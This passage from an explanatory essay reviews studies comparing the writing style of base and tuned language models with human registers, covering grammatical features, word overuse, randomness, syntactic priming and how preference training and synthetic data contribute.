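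Even with that instruction, tuned models usually write less like the original authors than base models do. This matters for the claim that tuning only selects a genre, which implies that tuned prose should resemble some kind of text that people already write. Biber's counts of grammatical features can help test this.

### Continuing human texts

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. Given the first passage, each model wrote 500 more words in the same style, which they compared with the second human passage. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. After removing refusals and unusable outputs, they had continuations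 from all six models for 8,290 texts.

The table shows some of the largest differences in grammar.

| Feature | GPT-4o's rate divided by the human rate |
| --- | --- |
| Present participial clauses | 5.3 |
| "That" clauses as subject | 2.6 |
| Nominalizations | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination (like words or phrases joined by "and") | 1.9 |
| Passives that don't name who acted | about 0.5 |

All four tuned models overused the first four features, while the Llama base models stayed close to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human text than smaller ones.

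A present participial clause uses an "-ing" verb to add an action to a sentence. GPT-4o wrote, "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The main verb is "dances", and "leaning" and "evading" add two more actions. Someone describing the same wrestling match aloud would probably use separate sentences, such as "Bryan is quick. He dances around the ring. Show keeps missing him."

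A nominalization is a noun made from a verb or adjective. The tuned Llama 3 70B wrote that certain schemes can "reduce deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution, while also promoting sustainable consumption patterns". Deforestation, destruction, pollution and consumption are nominalizations of things people do, but the sentence doesn't mention any people. It is dense with information and sounds like an official report.

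Vocabulary differed even more. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its outputs, 155 times as often. Such words are normal in a novel, but GPT-4o also used them in other kinds of text, which Reinhart and colleagues call genre misalignment.

A simple classifier could tell the base models' texts from human ones about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models, and a more flexible classifier did better. Base models also repeated themselves, and one text contained the name "Deborah" 308 times. The test also suits base models because they only have to continue a document, and 500 words of it make the genre very clear.

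Milička and colleagues found much the same with a different collection and 16 models. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts. Its average shift in style was about as large as the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts. Most models shifted in similar directions, towards dense information and explicit reference, and away from the involved style of conversation. The chat version of GPT-3.5 differed from the completion version mainly in fiction, and hardly at all in news and academic writing. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because OpenAI had also trained the completion version on human feedback.

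### Describing the situation instead

Because a long sample of text shows a model which patterns to copy, the prompts in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) described the situation and left out the original text. Seven tuned models wrote texts in five registers: conversations, news stories, introductions to research papers, wikiHow articles and short stories. The prompt for a conversation gave details such as the speakers and the topic, while the prompt for a news story gave a one-sentence summary.

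The researchers counted 67 of Biber's features in every text and compared whole collections using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = S(human, human) + S(model, model) − 2 × S(human, model)

Here S is the average similarity between texts from the two collections named. If the model's texts have the same mix of features as the human ones, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Because the measure compares the whole spread of texts, a model that always produced the average human text would still score badly.

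Two samples of 600 human texts were almost always less than about 0.0025 apart. In every register, every model's texts were further than that from the human texts. Including up to three human examples in the prompt sometimes narrowed the gap but never closed it.

Which model wrote most like humans depended on the register. Qwen 3 models, with only 8 and 32 billion parameters, came closest in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and wikiHow articles. An overall ranking would hide these differences, and a model's size is a poor guide to how closely it matches human writing.

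All the models used longer words than people did. They also overused participial clauses and nominalizations in every register, except for the Qwen models in stories. The models used ordinary nouns more often than people did in conversation, stories and how-to articles, but less often in research papers. Most models also made research papers more narrative than people do. These differences suggest that the models' writing varies less between registers than human writing does. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports the same pattern for ChatGPT with either of two prompts.

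Nieth and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about tuning because they left out base models, which tend not to follow such prompts. They note that Apertus had about 4 million tuning examples and Llama 3.3 over 10 million, and that Apertus was closer to human text in four of the five registers. But the models differ in their pretraining text too, so the comparison can't show that more tuning makes prose less human. The story prompt also made each answer begin "Certainly, here is my answer:", which is itself a strong cue for assistant prose.

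### Random numbers and poems

Tuning also makes a model's outputs more alike. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. Three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open recipe that starts with instruction tuning, then adds direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own tuned version.

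When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. When asked for sequences of ten numbers, the base models most often produced three repeats, while every tuned model most often produced none. A truly random sequence contains about three repeats on average, and only about one in 650 contains none.

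The models also played two games against software that had access to their move probabilities and countered the most likely move. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, instruction tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
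| Tulu, with DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Tuned models' less even choice of random numbers may not reflect a loss of ability. People asked for a random number also favour 7 and avoid repeats, so a tuned model may be answering more like a person in a conversation. The base models may be continuing something closer to a table of numbers, especially as West and Potts sometimes worded their prompts differently for the two kinds of model. Tuning could also have sharpened the probabilities without changing their order, but sampling the smaller tuned models at higher temperatures, which flattens the probabilities, didn't make their numbers as even as the base model's.

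In the poetry test, people compared four-line poems on four topics, with five poems per model on each topic. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant, and it won overall preference on only one. All five poems about sleep by Meta's tuned model began with "Softly". The base model's most original poem about coffee opened with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine". The test was small, but it shows how training on people's preferences could favour agreeable poems over unusual ones.

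### Copying a partner's grammar

People in conversation tend to reuse each other's sentence structures. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, tested whether models do the same. The study compared eight base models with their tuned versions at 1,901 points in human dialogues where a model had replaced one speaker's turns. A parser broke each turn into grammar rules, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and Eberstadt checked which rules from the human turn also appeared in the model's reply.

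Tuned models copied less than base models when Eberstadt compared replies with similar numbers of different grammatical rules. Their odds of reusing a rule were 0.60 times those of the base models. Without this control, their odds were 1.56 times those of the base models, but their replies also contained more grammatical structure, largely because they were longer, which gave them more chances to match.

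The adjustment also changed how the models compared with people. Without it, base models reused rules about as often as the human speakers or slightly more, and tuned models did so clearly more often than the speakers. With it, all the base models were well above the human rate, while the tuned models were much closer to that rate.

Tuned replies also overlapped more than base replies with turns taken at random from other conversations. Tuned models may use a fairly constant grammar that happens to match many sentences, and adjust it less to the person they are answering. Yet in all eight pairs, the tuned model's reply was closer in meaning to the previous turn, so tuning seems to make a model follow the content of a turn more closely while adapting less to its phrasing.

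That conclusion is tentative. The amount of structure in a reply itself results from tuning, so a comparison that holds structure constant can describe the difference but not isolate its cause. The dialogues came from websites for English learners, and the models were limited to 40 tokens per turn.

### A match, a blend or a new register?

The selection idea sets a limit on how far tuned prose can depart from human prose. If tuning changes only the genre weights, the rate r of any feature in tuned text is a weighted average of its rates in existing genres:

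r = Σ_g w_g r_g

where r_g is the rate in genre g and the weights w_g add up to 1. An average can't be higher than the highest rate that goes into it.

GPT-4o uses some words more often than any broad genre in Reinhart and colleagues' collection could. If a genre makes up a tenth of the text, a word can be at most ten times as common in that genre as in the whole collection, and only if it appears nowhere else. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often, and the tuned Llama 3 70B used "unease" 63 times as often. Almost certainly, no broad genre matches GPT-4o's rate of participial clauses either. If the six categories were equal in size, one would have to contain nearly nine tenths of all the participial clauses to match it.

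The combination of features in tuned models' writing doesn't fit one familiar kind of text, which counts against the idea that tuning selects a much narrower genre, perhaps sentimental fiction or promotional writing. In Biber's 1988 analysis, participial clauses tended to occur with the past tense in narrative, while nominalizations were typical of official and academic prose. GPT-4o uses many participial clauses and nominalizations. It also avoids passives, which academic writers use heavily. Nearly all the models that Nieth and colleagues tested used the past tense less than people did.

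Tuned models blend features of existing registers but use some of them in new proportions, so the evidence doesn't show a match with an existing register. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier studies, describes this writing as an emerging "new text type".

"Register" may still be the wrong name for how tuned models write, because the features of a register suit its situation. Dense, explicit prose may suit explaining any subject to strangers, which is a new and common situation for a writer, but tuned models also write this way in wrestling reports and casual conversation, where these features have no obvious use. Biber and Conrad use "style" for features that reflect a writer's taste more than the situation, which seems to better describe what tuned models carry from one register to another.

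The style also varies between companies' models. In a small comparison in *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in essays by GPT-4.1, 9.1 in essays by Claude Opus 4.6, and none in essays by Meta's tuned Llama models. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2.

Part of the change may still come from selecting a style the model could already produce. Milička and colleagues put the long ChatGPT system prompt before the texts they gave GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 then wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with a short prompt. Its weights were the same under both prompts, so the long prompt must have brought out a different way of writing.

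None of these studies compares an assistant's ordinary answers with human answers to the same questions. The closest case is wikiHow, where the models differed from human text much less, relative to the human baseline, than they did in conversation. Tuned models may therefore sound fairly human when they explain how to do something, and strange mainly when they use the same style elsewhere.

### Preference training and synthetic data

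Instruction tuning itself may not cause the style. Most tuned models also go through preference training, and many of the responses they learn from come from other models. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the differences to instruction tuning but accept that they can't identify the cause more precisely, because the companies don't publicly document the process.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for an effect of human preferences on word choice. They had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue medical abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the tuned model 51.4 times. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. They then showed people pairs of abstracts similar in length and content, one with more of the words the tuned model favoured. People chose that version 52.4% of the time.

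A preference this small can still have a large effect. In the standard theory behind DPO, the ideal tuned model satisfies

p_tuned(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) measures how much people like response y, and β controls how far training may move the model. A preference of 52.4% to 47.6% means odds of 1.1 to 1. With β at 0.1, a common setting, training raises those odds to the tenth power, which makes the preferred version about 2.6 times as likely relative to the other as it was in the base model. Training can therefore push a feature beyond its rate in any human genre, simply because people slightly prefer text that has more of it.

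However, Juzek and Ward's comparison of Llama models doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning. Their experiment also suggests that people notice some of these words, since participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced".

Models saved after each stage of training provide better evidence. In West and Potts' tests, the version with instruction tuning alone was usually the closest to the base model. Talkie's tendency to write in lists likewise appeared during preference training.

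Results from Olmo 3 7B show that the choice of training text also matters. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 15 tasks to measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The Think version learned from reasoning written by two other models, and the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change after instruction tuning | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Share of base model's diversity left |
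| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruction tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both versions that went through it, so preference training can't be the whole explanation. But the size of the loss varied with the responses the model learned from. The two versions aren't fully independent, because the developers started the Instruct version from the Think version's instruction-tuned weights. The comparison also measures variety, not register, and a model could write many different answers in the same style.

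Training on synthetic data doesn't always make a model's writing less like human writing. Qwen's developers used synthetic text and trained their models on the outputs of larger ones, yet these models' writing was among the closest to human text in Nieth and colleagues' tests.

The objection is therefore largely right about the cause. Instruction tuning teaches whatever style its responses have, and preference training strengthens whatever its judges reward. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that base and tuned models disagree on only a small share of tokens, many of them stylistic. Register depends on how often features of language appear, so a small but consistent change in word choice can alter it considerably. But tuning can do more than select an existing human genre, since both kinds of training can produce proportions of these features that no human genre has.

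Newer base models may already have learned this style from chatbot text on the web. If so, tuning can select it like any other style. Counting Biber's features in Olmo 3's base model and in each later saved version would show how much of the style the base model already had and which stage of training added the rest.
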